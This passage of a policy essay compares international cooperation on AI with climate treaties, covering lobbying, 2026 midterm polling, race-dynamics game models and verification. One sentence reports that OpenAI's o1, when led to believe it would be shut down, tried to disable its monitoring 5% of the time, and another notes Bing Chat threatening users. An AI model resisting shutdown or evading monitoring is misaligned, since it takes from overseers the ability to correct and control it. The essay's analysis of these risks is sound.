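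The case for thresholds is weaker than it looks. In Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments, groups cooperated when they knew exactly where disaster would begin, but a legal threshold is only a line that governments have chosen. It makes a developer's compliance easier to check, but if nobody knows where the real danger starts, each country may still be tempted to go a little further than the others. The line can also go out of date, as the 1992 list of industrialised countries did. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommends that policy makers be able to change both the level of a threshold and what it measures.

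Governments could in principle start with a loose agreement and add penalties later, as they did for ozone, but the Paris Agreement is eleven years old and still has no penalties.

Wilkinson and colleagues, writing for the London think tank Chatham House, doubt that governments will agree on much before a crisis. They point to the 1986 Chernobyl accident, which led to nuclear safety conventions that Cold War tensions had blocked, and to the 2007–08 financial crisis, which led to stricter rules for banks. They want governments to prepare by drafting treaties, agreeing on "red lines" and giving their AI safety institutes formal powers to respond in an emergency.

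Crises that led to new rules are easier to remember than those that didn't, and Wilkinson and colleagues treat the disjointed response to COVID-19 as a warning. Climate change isn't one of their case studies, and it only partly fits their argument. The agreements governments reached before much harm had occurred were indeed weak, but heatwaves and wildfires have not produced stronger ones, perhaps because no single disaster was clearly caused by emissions. The ozone treaty is harder to reconcile with their argument. The discovery of the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985 alarmed governments, but they agreed to cuts without waiting for a deadly catastrophe.

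Perlo and the Chatham House group disagree about whether talks can succeed now, but they recommend nearly the same first step. Both want governments to have a text ready when the risks become concrete.

### Whether AI companies are repeating the oil companies' campaign

Casper and colleagues argue that industries facing regulation tend to follow a "Deny and Delay Playbook", and that demands for more evidence about AI can serve the same purpose as the oil industry's campaigns. They print three quotations without names and ask readers to guess who said what. One comes from a doctor who testified to Congress about tobacco in 1965, and another from Fred Singer's 1990 paper on warming. The third comes from a 2024 letter in which Representative Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress opposed SB 1047, a California bill aimed at catastrophic harm from the most advanced AI models.

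The similarity between the quotations is weak evidence of a shared strategy, because people who sincerely think the evidence is thin will say much the same as people who are hiding it. Lofgren was also not speaking for a company. Casper and colleagues also found that a 2024 article calling for "evidence-based" AI policy did not list the industry ties of five of its 17 authors. That is a failure of disclosure, but it does not show that the article was wrong.

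Casper and colleagues' better argument is that waiting for evidence before regulating can prevent people from getting it. In February 2023 Microsoft released Bing Chat, a chatbot that sometimes threatened its users. The company fixed the problem but never published a report on what had caused it. Casper and colleagues therefore want the first AI rules to make companies produce and share evidence. A government could require this without first deciding how dangerous AI is.

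The California report uses the oil case more cautiously. Governor Gavin Newsom requested it in September 2024, the month he vetoed SB 1047. Fei-Fei Li, who co-led it, and Percy Liang, one of its senior advisers, were among the five researchers whose industry ties Casper and colleagues had listed. In the report, Bommasani and colleagues conclude from the oil companies' history that outsiders should check what companies say about their own risks. They say they are not suggesting that AI companies have the same incentives or motives as oil companies.

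They also call the oil companies' internal evidence "conclusive", which is too strong given the doubts that the industry's own consultant expressed in 1980. Since governments had much the same science, outside checks on Exxon would probably have changed little. Such checks could matter more for AI, because developers know things about their models that nobody else does. In a 2024 index that Bommasani and colleagues cite, the main developers averaged 31% for openness about how they reduce risks and 15% for openness about their models' effects on the world.

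The main evidence against the comparison is that AI companies have publicly warned about their own product. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement by the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. It called for the risk of extinction from AI to be treated as a global priority on the scale of pandemics and nuclear war. The oil companies' chief executives issued no such warning in the 1980s. AI developers also publish some unflattering test results. OpenAI reported that its o1 model, when led to believe it was being monitored and would be shut down, tried to disable the monitoring 5% of the time.

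Some in the industry disagree with the warnings. Perlo notes that Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, called claims of an existential threat "complete B.S." Signing a statement also requires nothing of a company. In August 2024, fifteen months after its chief executive signed one, OpenAI opposed SB 1047 and argued that the federal government should make such rules.

So "deny" describes the leading AI developers poorly, though "delay" fits some of them. The closer parallel is with the oil industry's arguments about cost.

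### Lobbying and election spending

The AI industry is spending heavily on politics. Mills (2026), in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, reports that Leading the Future, a political network, announced about $100 million in backing when it launched in August 2025. Its supporters include Silicon Valley investors and OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman. Its affiliates backed candidates of both parties in the 2026 midterm elections. Adjusted for inflation, the $100 million is about four times what the Global Climate Coalition and its allies spent on advertisements against the Kyoto Protocol in 1997.

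Both sides of the debate over AI rules have received campaign money. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safety rules. No large oil company funded the campaign for climate rules in the 1990s. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, found that the well-funded groups opposed to stricter AI rules struggled to turn their spending into victories. These groups may still have influenced what candidates were willing to propose, which election results do not show.

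The digital industry's spending on lobbying in Brussels rose by more than 50% in four years, to $175 million in 2025, according to figures Wilkinson and colleagues took from Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying. The total covers all digital companies and doesn't separate out AI. Wilkinson and colleagues also report that France and Germany lobbied to weaken the EU AI Act's requirements for the large models that many products are built on, citing competitiveness. This is quite close to the climate record, in which coal companies and carmakers also got governments to argue for them.

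### Concern about AI and votes about AI

Many people worry about AI, as they do about climate change, but few treat either as a top issue. In an October 2026 poll, 64% of Americans said that AI was developing too fast (Bull, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). But in Echelon Insights' *June 2026 Voter Omnibus Topline* (2026), only 4% of voters named AI as one of the country's two biggest issues, while 6% named the environment and climate change and 46% named the cost of living.

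AI has reached this level much faster than climate change did. In January 2026 the polling firm Blue Rose Research (2026) ranked AI 29th of 39 issues in importance, but found that it had risen more than any other issue over the previous year.

How important AI appeared to be in the midterm elections of 3 November 2026 depended mostly on how pollsters asked about it. *Data Center Doldrums* (Lundry, 2026) compares several of the surveys. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) adds an NBC News poll from October, and Mills adds a survey by Cygnal, a Republican polling firm.

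| Survey | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cygnal, after the election | AI as what drove the person's vote | 1% |
| NBC News, October | AI data centres as the country's most important issue | 3% |
| TrueDot, 29 October | Data centres as the most important issue in the person's vote | 3% |
| AP Voter Poll | AI data centres as "crucial" to the person's vote | About 25% |
| TrueDot, half the sample | Whether candidates' positions on data centres influenced the vote at all, and then how much | 33% |
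| NBC News exit poll | AI and data centres as a "crucial" or "major" factor | 56% |
| TrueDot, other half | How much those positions influenced the vote ("a lot" or "some") | 57% |

TrueDot randomly assigned respondents to the two versions of its question, so the 24-point difference comes from the wording. People asked how much something mattered tend to give it some credit, and fewer do if they can first say it didn't matter. OpenAI paid for the TrueDot survey and had an interest in a low figure, but NBC's October poll also found 3%.

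The 56% in NBC's exit poll is also less impressive when compared with the figures for other issues. About 90% of voters called government corruption a crucial or major factor, and nearly as many said the same about the cost of living. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) lists the economy, health care and the war with Iran as voters' top priorities just before the election.

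### What people are worried about

When voters could decide on data centres directly, they almost always voted to restrict them. Lundry counted 47 local ballot measures in ten states, and the side that wanted restrictions won 46, usually by a wide margin. Other counts include fewer measures but show nearly the same result.

Most of this opposition came from concerns other than dangerous AI. When TrueDot asked voters what worried them about data centres, 23% chose higher electricity bills and 15% chose harms from AI. "AI harms" could mean anything from fraud to catastrophe, so the survey does not show how many voters had extreme risks in mind. Lundry concludes that voters were angry about the cost of living, and that a data centre was one cause they could see and vote against.

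The same measures suggest that it would be harder to win public support for rules on AI models. Restrictions won 81% on average when voters gave their opinion on having data centres at all, but only 51% in the five votes on general procedures, such as requiring a public vote on large developments. An international agreement on testing and reporting would consist almost entirely of procedures. Five local votes are too few to prove much, but they fit the climate record, in which people supported action in general and paid little attention to treaty rules.

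Fear of losing work to AI is growing too. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports that 27% of American workers worried that technology could make their jobs obsolete, up seven points in a year. Child safety appears more often as a starting point for legislation than as a reason people gave for their vote. In the webinar Mills reported on, Nick Penniman, who runs the political reform group Issue One, said he understood the case for starting with children but thought that approach was too slow. He wants a federal agency that can evaluate AI systems before release.

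Candidates noticed the anger about data centres. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) reports that Democrats who took a hard line on data centres won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia, all long held by Republicans. But Democrats did well almost everywhere, and Reason cites an analysis in which those who featured data centres in their advertisements tended to do worse than those who did not.

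AI is not yet as partisan an issue as climate change. In CBS News's exit poll, 87% of Democrats and 62% of Republicans opposed a data centre in their community, so politicians in both parties have a reason to respond. However, that 25-point gap is already slightly wider than the partisan gap in 2001 over whether humans were causing global warming. The questions are too different for a close comparison, but a gap of this size can grow, as it did on climate change.

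The attention AI now gets may therefore do little for an international agreement. A town that bans data centres protects its own electricity supply, but the developer can build elsewhere. Voters who want cheaper power have no particular reason to support tests for dangerous capabilities. They might still help indirectly if politicians learn that restricting AI companies is popular and become more willing to regulate the models too.

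### What governments have agreed so far

Governments have made few binding promises about AI. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened a framework convention on AI for signature in 2024. Critics object to its exceptions for private companies and the military, according to Harvard International Review. The Biden administration signed it but did not get the Senate's approval. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, the United States and Britain declined to sign even a non-binding declaration.

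In 2025 the UN General Assembly set the terms for a scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue between governments. The panel resembles the IPCC, and according to Harvard International Review, most experts who compare AI with climate change prefer this kind of body to a treaty. Wilkinson and colleagues think governments cannot even agree on basic facts, so a shared assessment of the risks would be useful. But the United States did not accept a binding target at Rio, even after the IPCC's first report in 1990. Wilkinson and colleagues also warn that because the UN usually decides by consensus, any agreement on AI could be limited to what the least willing government will accept.

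The United States and China have started to talk directly about AI. Axios reported that after a summit in September 2026, the American government announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for dealing with AI incidents. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said the two leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America reported that no written statement from the talks included this.

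The obvious climate parallel to the 2026 talks is the joint announcement that the United States and China made in November 2014. It contained emissions targets, and other governments could check later whether the two countries had met them. The 2026 talks have not yet produced a promise about AI that anyone could check.

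## Where the comparison with AI fails

An emitter bears only a small share of the harm it causes, but a country whose developers lost control of a very capable AI system would suffer along with everyone else. *The Selfish Moratorium*, from the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, contrasts the risk of losing control with the atomic bomb, which mainly endangered its target.

This difference ought to make an agreement on AI easier, because a government could hold back purely to protect its own citizens. But a country that gets ahead in AI may gain far more than one that burns extra coal, and part of that gain may be its rivals' loss. Which of these matters more depends on how large the danger is compared with the gain.

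### A race between two countries

Suppose two countries can each race to build the most capable AI or hold back. If only one races, it gains 10 and the other loses 10. If both race, neither gets ahead, so these gains and losses cancel out. Racing also risks a catastrophe in which each country loses D. The probability of catastrophe is p1 if one country races and p2 if both do. If neither races, each gets 0.

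1. If its rival holds back, a country gets 0 by holding back too and 10 − p1·D by racing. Mutual restraint is therefore stable when p1·D exceeds 10.
2. If its rival races, a country gets −10 − p1·D by holding back and −p2·D by racing. Mutual racing is therefore stable when (p2 − p1)·D is below 10.

With p1 at 0.20 and p2 at 0.25, the outcome depends on D.

| Cost of catastrophe to each country (D) | Neither races | One races: the racer | One races: the other | Both race | Stable outcomes |
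|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 6 | −14 | −5 | Both race |
| 100 | 0 | −10 | −30 | −25 | Neither races, or both do |
| 300 | 0 | −50 | −70 | −75 | Neither races |

When the cost is 20, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by racing whatever the other does, so both end up with −5 when they could have had 0. When the cost is 100, they are in a coordination game. Racing alone loses 10, so neither wants to start, but a country that expects its rival to race should race too. The prisoner's dilemma becomes a coordination game at a cost of 50. Above 200, a country does better by holding back even if its rival races.

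Greater danger does not help a climate treaty in this way. In the simple coalition model, the treaty never grows beyond three members, however much damage a tonne of emissions does, because the gain from free-riding grows along with the gain from cooperating.

However, the people making the decision have to believe the danger is large. An official who puts the risk from a single racer at 1% instead of 20% would have to expect a loss of over 1,000 from a catastrophe, a hundred times the prize, before restraint made sense. Countries in a coordination game also need some trust in each other. If a catastrophe would mean a loss of 100, a country should hold back when it sees more than a one-in-three chance that its rival will too. If the loss would be 60, it needs to be about 78% sure.

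### Why two models of the race disagree

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), from the American research organisation RAND, uses a similar model. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, here means AI that can replace human thinking in most or all economic and military tasks. Each country develops it either at a baseline pace or at an accelerated pace that neglects risk. Suppose being first is worth 80 points more than being second. If only one country accelerates, its chance of being first rises from 50% to 75%, so accelerating is worth 20 points. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if the shared harm from risky development is below 20 points, and in a coordination game, where mutual restraint can last, if it is above 20.

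Tan's *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025, revised May 2026) finds that even an enormous shared danger does not deter a race. Suppose deploying AGI costs 10, the system has an 80% chance of being safe, and the first country to deploy takes the whole prize. If the system is unsafe, both countries lose D.

A country in Tan's model chooses between deploying first and letting its rival do so. The expected loss from an unsafe system is 0.2·D either way, where D is the damage from a catastrophe, so it doesn't affect the choice. The country weighs 80% of the prize against a cost of 10, so it prefers to deploy first once the prize exceeds 12.5, whether D is 100 or 1,000. But if D is 100, deployment has a positive expected value only when the prize exceeds 37.5. Tan calls the range between these two thresholds the "suicide region", and it widens as D grows.

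The papers reach different conclusions mainly because they make different assumptions about the rival. Abraham and colleagues model a choice made before the race begins, when the rival might still hold back. Tan models a race already under way, in which the rival will deploy if the country does not. The two-country example can produce both results. If one racer is enough to create the full risk, p1 equals p2, and a country whose rival is certain to race expects to lose p2·D whether or not it races. Racing then saves it 10, however large D is. Abraham and colleagues also assume that one racer creates the full risk, so mutual racing remains stable in their model too. In both models, fear alone will not stop a race if each side is certain that the other will continue.

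But Tan's result depends on that equality. If the probabilities are 0.20 and 0.25, a country should drop out of the race once the loss from catastrophe passes 200, even if its rival carries on. Dropping out could reduce the risk if a leader without a close competitor spends longer on safety tests. In Tan's model, AGI is safer the later it arrives, but the model compares going first and going second at the same launch date, so it leaves this benefit out. It also leaves out the option of both countries stopping together, which an agreement would offer.

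Tan also finds that a country has an extra reason to race if it trusts its own safety work more than its rival's, and that this reason gets stronger as the feared catastrophe gets worse. If the country gives its own system an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's 70%, and counts a catastrophe as a loss of 100, going first is worth an extra 10. Climate policy has no real parallel, because no government burns coal to stop a less careful country from burning it first.

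Tan proposes requiring developers to post a deposit that they forfeit if they deploy without a safety certificate. Tan also proposes that the winner share the prize with the loser. The deposit would have to be twice what a catastrophe costs each country to remove the suicide region, and Tan concedes that nobody could pay that if the catastrophe were global ruin. Sharing looks more practical. In the example with a cost of 100, promising the loser 40% of the prize would make countries wait until deployment was worthwhile for both of them together. The Montreal Protocol's fund also paid countries to cooperate, but it never had to divide a prize this large.

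### When a pause serves a state's own interest

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states competing to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people in nearly every economically important field. In this model, one state can lower the risk of catastrophe by pausing, even if the other races. Racing makes a state more likely to win, but its victory carries a 15% chance of catastrophe, while victory by a state that pauses carries none. In the main case, where the two states are equal, the risk is 15% if both race and about 12% if only one does, because the state that pauses sometimes wins anyway.

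Their formulas give the following thresholds for two equal states. The cost of catastrophe is a multiple of the value of winning safely.

| Prize | Outcome of the race | A state pauses if its rival does | A state pauses whatever its rival does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all | Fairly predictable | Cost above 1.6 | Cost above 8.9 |
| Winner takes all | Less predictable | Cost above 0.8 | Cost above 2.2 |
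| Loser still gets 30% | Fairly predictable | Cost above 0.8 | Cost above 5.9 |

Even in a winner-takes-all race, a selfish state could want a mutual moratorium if losing control would be more than 1.6 times as bad as winning would be good. A smaller prize or a less certain victory lowers the threshold.

A state that is behind is harder to persuade to pause. Suppose one state would win 88% of the time if both behaved alike. In the table's first case, that state would agree to a mutual pause however small the danger, while its rival would agree only if the loss from catastrophe exceeded 3.6. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) also links unsafe choices to being behind. In its game, two players who always chose safe development could expect a total of 59 each, and two who never did could expect 68 each if they escaped disaster. Unsafe play was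 therefore better for both unless the risk of disaster exceeded about 13%.

If the United States is ahead, the model implies that China would be the one reluctant to pause. But *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) says that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. In the United States, a congressional commission recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" for AGI in 2024, and President Trump has said, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" The United States may therefore be driving the race even though, by this model, it would gain the most from a pause.

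The model makes a moratorium look easier than it would be. In it, a pause removes all the danger and one side still eventually wins, so a state that pauses slows down but keeps its chance of winning. A real moratorium might postpone superintelligence for decades. Roussel and colleagues also argue that governments increasingly fear losing control, but most of their evidence dates from 2023 and 2024. That evidence includes an American executive order on AI safety that President Trump revoked in January 2025.

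### How many countries have to agree

The climate convention has 198 members, and its five largest emitters (China, the United States, India, the EU and Russia) produce only about three-fifths of greenhouse gases. Roussel and colleagues consider two states enough for a model of superintelligence, because much of the computing power and talent is concentrated in a few places. The coalition model's limit of three members is disastrous for a climate treaty, but an AI treaty with three members might cover most of the world's advanced AI development.

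On the other hand, an AI treaty may need all of those members. Slowing climate change depends on the total effort of all countries, so Monaco and Montenegro can stay out without doing much harm, whereas eradicating polio depends on the least successful country, because the disease can spread again from there (Anomaly 2009, reviewing Barrett's *Why Cooperate?*). Preventing a loss of control over AI may be more like eradicating polio. A climate treaty covering 90% of emissions can deliver much of the benefit of a universal one, but in the two-country example, one country racing alone creates four-fifths of the risk that two would.

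The number of countries that an agreement must include could also grow. Better chips and methods make it cheaper to reach a given level of capability, and a developer that publishes a model's weights cannot take them back. An agreement between the United States and China might therefore work for a few years and then need members that had no part in writing it. Climate negotiators had a similar problem when emissions grew fastest in countries outside the 1992 list.

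A count of countries also leaves out the companies and politicians inside them. Abraham and colleagues assume that governments control the pace of development. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that a ruling party facing an election may put short-term advantage above the national interest. Aklin and Mildenberger's objection to free-riding models therefore applies to these models too. Even if a moratorium were good for the United States, AI companies would have reason to oppose it, and a treaty would need 67 votes in the Senate.

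### Damage that builds up and damage that comes at once

Warming grows with total CO2 emissions, so a government that acts late can still prevent some of it, but a single loss of control over AI might be impossible to reverse. *Why AGI is not like climate change* (2025), an essay on a personal website, argues that climate cooperation gets easier over time because damage accumulates visibly and governments meet repeatedly, which turns a prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game. It argues that the race to AGI remains a prisoner's dilemma because the winner may secure its lead permanently and rivals cannot see the danger growing.

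The essay is too hopeful about climate change. Global emissions have not begun to fall 34 years after Rio, and worse heatwaves have not led to stronger agreements. The essay also leaves more room for agreement on AI than its title suggests. It accepts that the advantage from racing may be illusory, because a country that rushes is more likely to lose control of what it builds. If governments came to believe this, AGI could become a coordination game too, but they would have to learn it from research and persuasion before a catastrophe.

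Sudden harm has a political advantage, because officials who restrained AI might protect themselves and their own voters, whereas most of the benefit of cutting emissions goes to people who live later. But sudden harm can also make cooperation harder. In Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments, groups usually failed to cooperate when they did not know where disaster would begin, and nobody knows how capable an AI system must be before its developers lose control of it. Players can tolerate more uncertainty when the loss is larger, so this uncertainty matters less if governments expect the worst.

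A smaller AI disaster might serve as a warning. In the two-country example, restraint would become possible if the disaster raised governments' estimate of a catastrophe's harm from 20 to 100. Tan expects such a warning to change little unless it also leads governments to change the payoffs, and thinks it could even lead a country to speed up if it trusts its own safety work more than its rival's. The two views are compatible. A warning is more likely to help if it comes while each government still thinks the other might stop.

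The contrast between gradual and sudden harm is also less sharp than it appears. The climate has tipping points, and a polar ice sheet that passes one could go on melting for centuries. AI already causes harms that build up slowly. Abraham and colleagues mention biased algorithms, lost privacy, copyright infringement and growing energy use. The people harmed are scattered and the companies that profit are well organised, so the politics may closely resemble that of climate change.

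Even the danger of losing control of AI can build up over time. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that each choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a steady rate. Disaster becomes possible when the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, and its likelihood rises or stays the same as the gap widens. A pause does not remove the risk at once, because existing systems stay dangerous until safety research catches up. Carbon dioxide likewise stays in the air after a country stops emitting it.

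In their model, both firms race if the risk is low. At intermediate levels they may race or hold back, and at high levels racing forever is no longer an equilibrium. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, finds something similar for the United States and China. In the simplest version of Root's model, each country sabotages the other's progress. Repeating the game makes the rivalry worse, but adding risks that accumulate could create conditions for cooperation.

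### What other countries can check

Burning a tonne of a given type of coal releases a predictable amount of CO2, and companies and governments keep records of the fuel they mine, trade and burn. Outsiders can therefore estimate American emissions even though the United States has stopped reporting them. These estimates can be wrong. In 2015 China revised its past coal use upward, by as much as 17% for some years. Methane leaks are also harder to measure than CO2 from fuel.

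AI is much harder to count than missiles or planes, as Rendall and colleagues point out, and tests of what it can do are imprecise. Satellites can photograph a large data centre but can't show whether its computers are training a dangerous model or answering customers' questions, and a better training method may leave no outward trace.

Fudenberg and Koh show how secrecy can undermine restraint. In one version of their model, a firm can hide its progress until it deploys a new system. If safety research moves at half the maximum speed of development, a firm that secretly develops at full speed for a year gains a lead worth six months of full-speed work over a rival that keeps to the pace of safety research. The rival can start racing when it finds out, but it cannot erase the lead. At intermediate risk, restraint therefore lasts only if firms cannot hide their progress for long. If the risk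 is high enough, a firm gains nothing by racing in secret, so restraint can last however long firms can hide their progress. The model is about firms, but Fudenberg and Koh think it might also apply to the United States and China.

Governments can secretly break arms treaties when they cannot check each other. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) describes how the Soviet Union secretly developed biological weapons under a convention that had no inspections, until defectors exposed the programme. The United States later rejected a proposal for verification, partly to protect proprietary information. AI companies would raise the same objection, and China is reportedly unwilling to let outsiders see model weights.

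Inspections can work when both sides want them. Under the first START treaty on nuclear weapons, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to let each other's inspectors watch certain facilities around the clock. But inspections depend on both sides continuing to consent. In August 2022, Russia halted inspections under a later treaty. Both countries promised to keep to its limits, but without inspections neither could easily confirm that the other was doing so.

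Governments could start with computing power, which is easier to measure than capability. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that independent evaluators work inside AI companies and report on progress before a system is deployed. But Tan warns that a country that learns its rival is about to win may rush out an unsafe system of its own. Inspectors might reduce this danger by reporting only whether anyone has broken a limit, not how close each side is to it.

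Climate negotiators had better information than AI negotiators are likely to get, and the Kyoto Protocol still failed. Everyone could see that Canada was exceeding its emissions limit, but the protocol let it withdraw without a penalty. Verification matters more in a coordination game, where a country may be willing to hold back if it knows that its rival is doing the same.

### What restraint costs

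When Anomaly compared Kyoto with the Montreal Protocol in 2009, CFCs had cheap substitutes, while clean energy was still expensive. Solar power has since become so cheap that many governments can cut emissions and save money. Holding back on AI, by contrast, may become more expensive as the systems bring in more revenue. The revenue of developers such as Anthropic has grown strongly since early 2025, so a limit on their most capable models would now put far more income at risk.

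Abraham and colleagues include such earnings in a longer version of their model, in which AGI may or may not arrive in each round and countries profit from ordinary AI in the meantime. If the danger outweighs the advantage of being first by 5, restraint lasts when earnings are equal. But it fails once a country can earn about 0.56 more per round by accelerating alone, assuming that AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in any round and countries never change their strategy. As in climate policy, a modest profit now can outweigh a much larger loss later.

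Climate policy gained domestic allies over time in the companies that make solar panels and batteries, whereas each year of growth in AI gives more money and influence to companies that a strict limit would hurt. Workers who lose their jobs to AI may organise against these companies, but they might ask for protection from automation and show little interest in catastrophic risk.

But a limit on the most dangerous development need not stop companies from selling the systems they already have. Safety research could also make restraint easier, somewhat as cheap solar power did for climate policy. In an example from Fudenberg and Koh, if safety research moves at half the maximum speed of development, restraint becomes possible when the rate at which disaster strikes passes 0.5. At 90% of the maximum speed, that threshold falls to 0.1. One country could pay for the research and share it, much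 as Denmark and Germany paid to make wind power cheaper for everyone. Even very fast safety research does not guarantee restraint, though, because at some levels of risk two competing firms may still race if each expects the other to.

Winning the AI race may also bring a smaller advantage than the competing countries think. Rendall and colleagues cite analysts who expect espionage to wipe out any lead quickly. If those analysts are right, a country gains less by winning and so gives up less by holding back.

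### The difference in pace

Governments took 23 years to get from the Rio summit to the Paris Agreement. The list of industrialised countries went out of date in that time, but a tonne of the CO2 they were trying to limit had much the same effect on the climate in 2015 as in 1992.

AI changed more between the summers of 2025 and 2026 than coal plants did in those 23 years. When Epoch AI, a research group, launched the hardest part of its FrontierMath test in July 2025, the best system solved about 5% of the problems. Within a year, the best score was several times as high. The Kyoto Protocol took more than seven years to enter into force after governments agreed on it. An AI treaty that took as long would probably set limits for systems that nobody used any more.

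Expectations about AI have also changed quickly. According to Rendall and colleagues, AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a 50% chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047, and many experts now expect this within a decade. Sceptics reply that new ideas still have to go through procurement and production before they transform an economy. That is a good reason to expect slower economic change, but it is less reassuring about a system that becomes dangerous while its developers are still testing it.

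The climate talks were slow mainly because governments disagreed. Two governments that wanted to restrain AI could act faster than nearly 200 that did not want to cut emissions. They could also agree to limit the pace of AI development. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for slowing development so that safety research and institutions could catch up. If the limit rose as safety research advanced, governments would not have to negotiate a new treaty for every generation of models.

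AI's faster pace also makes a promise politically riskier for the leader who makes it. Unlike a leader who sets a net-zero target for 2050, a president who accepted a limit on AI would probably have to enforce it within the same term, against companies that were losing money because of it.
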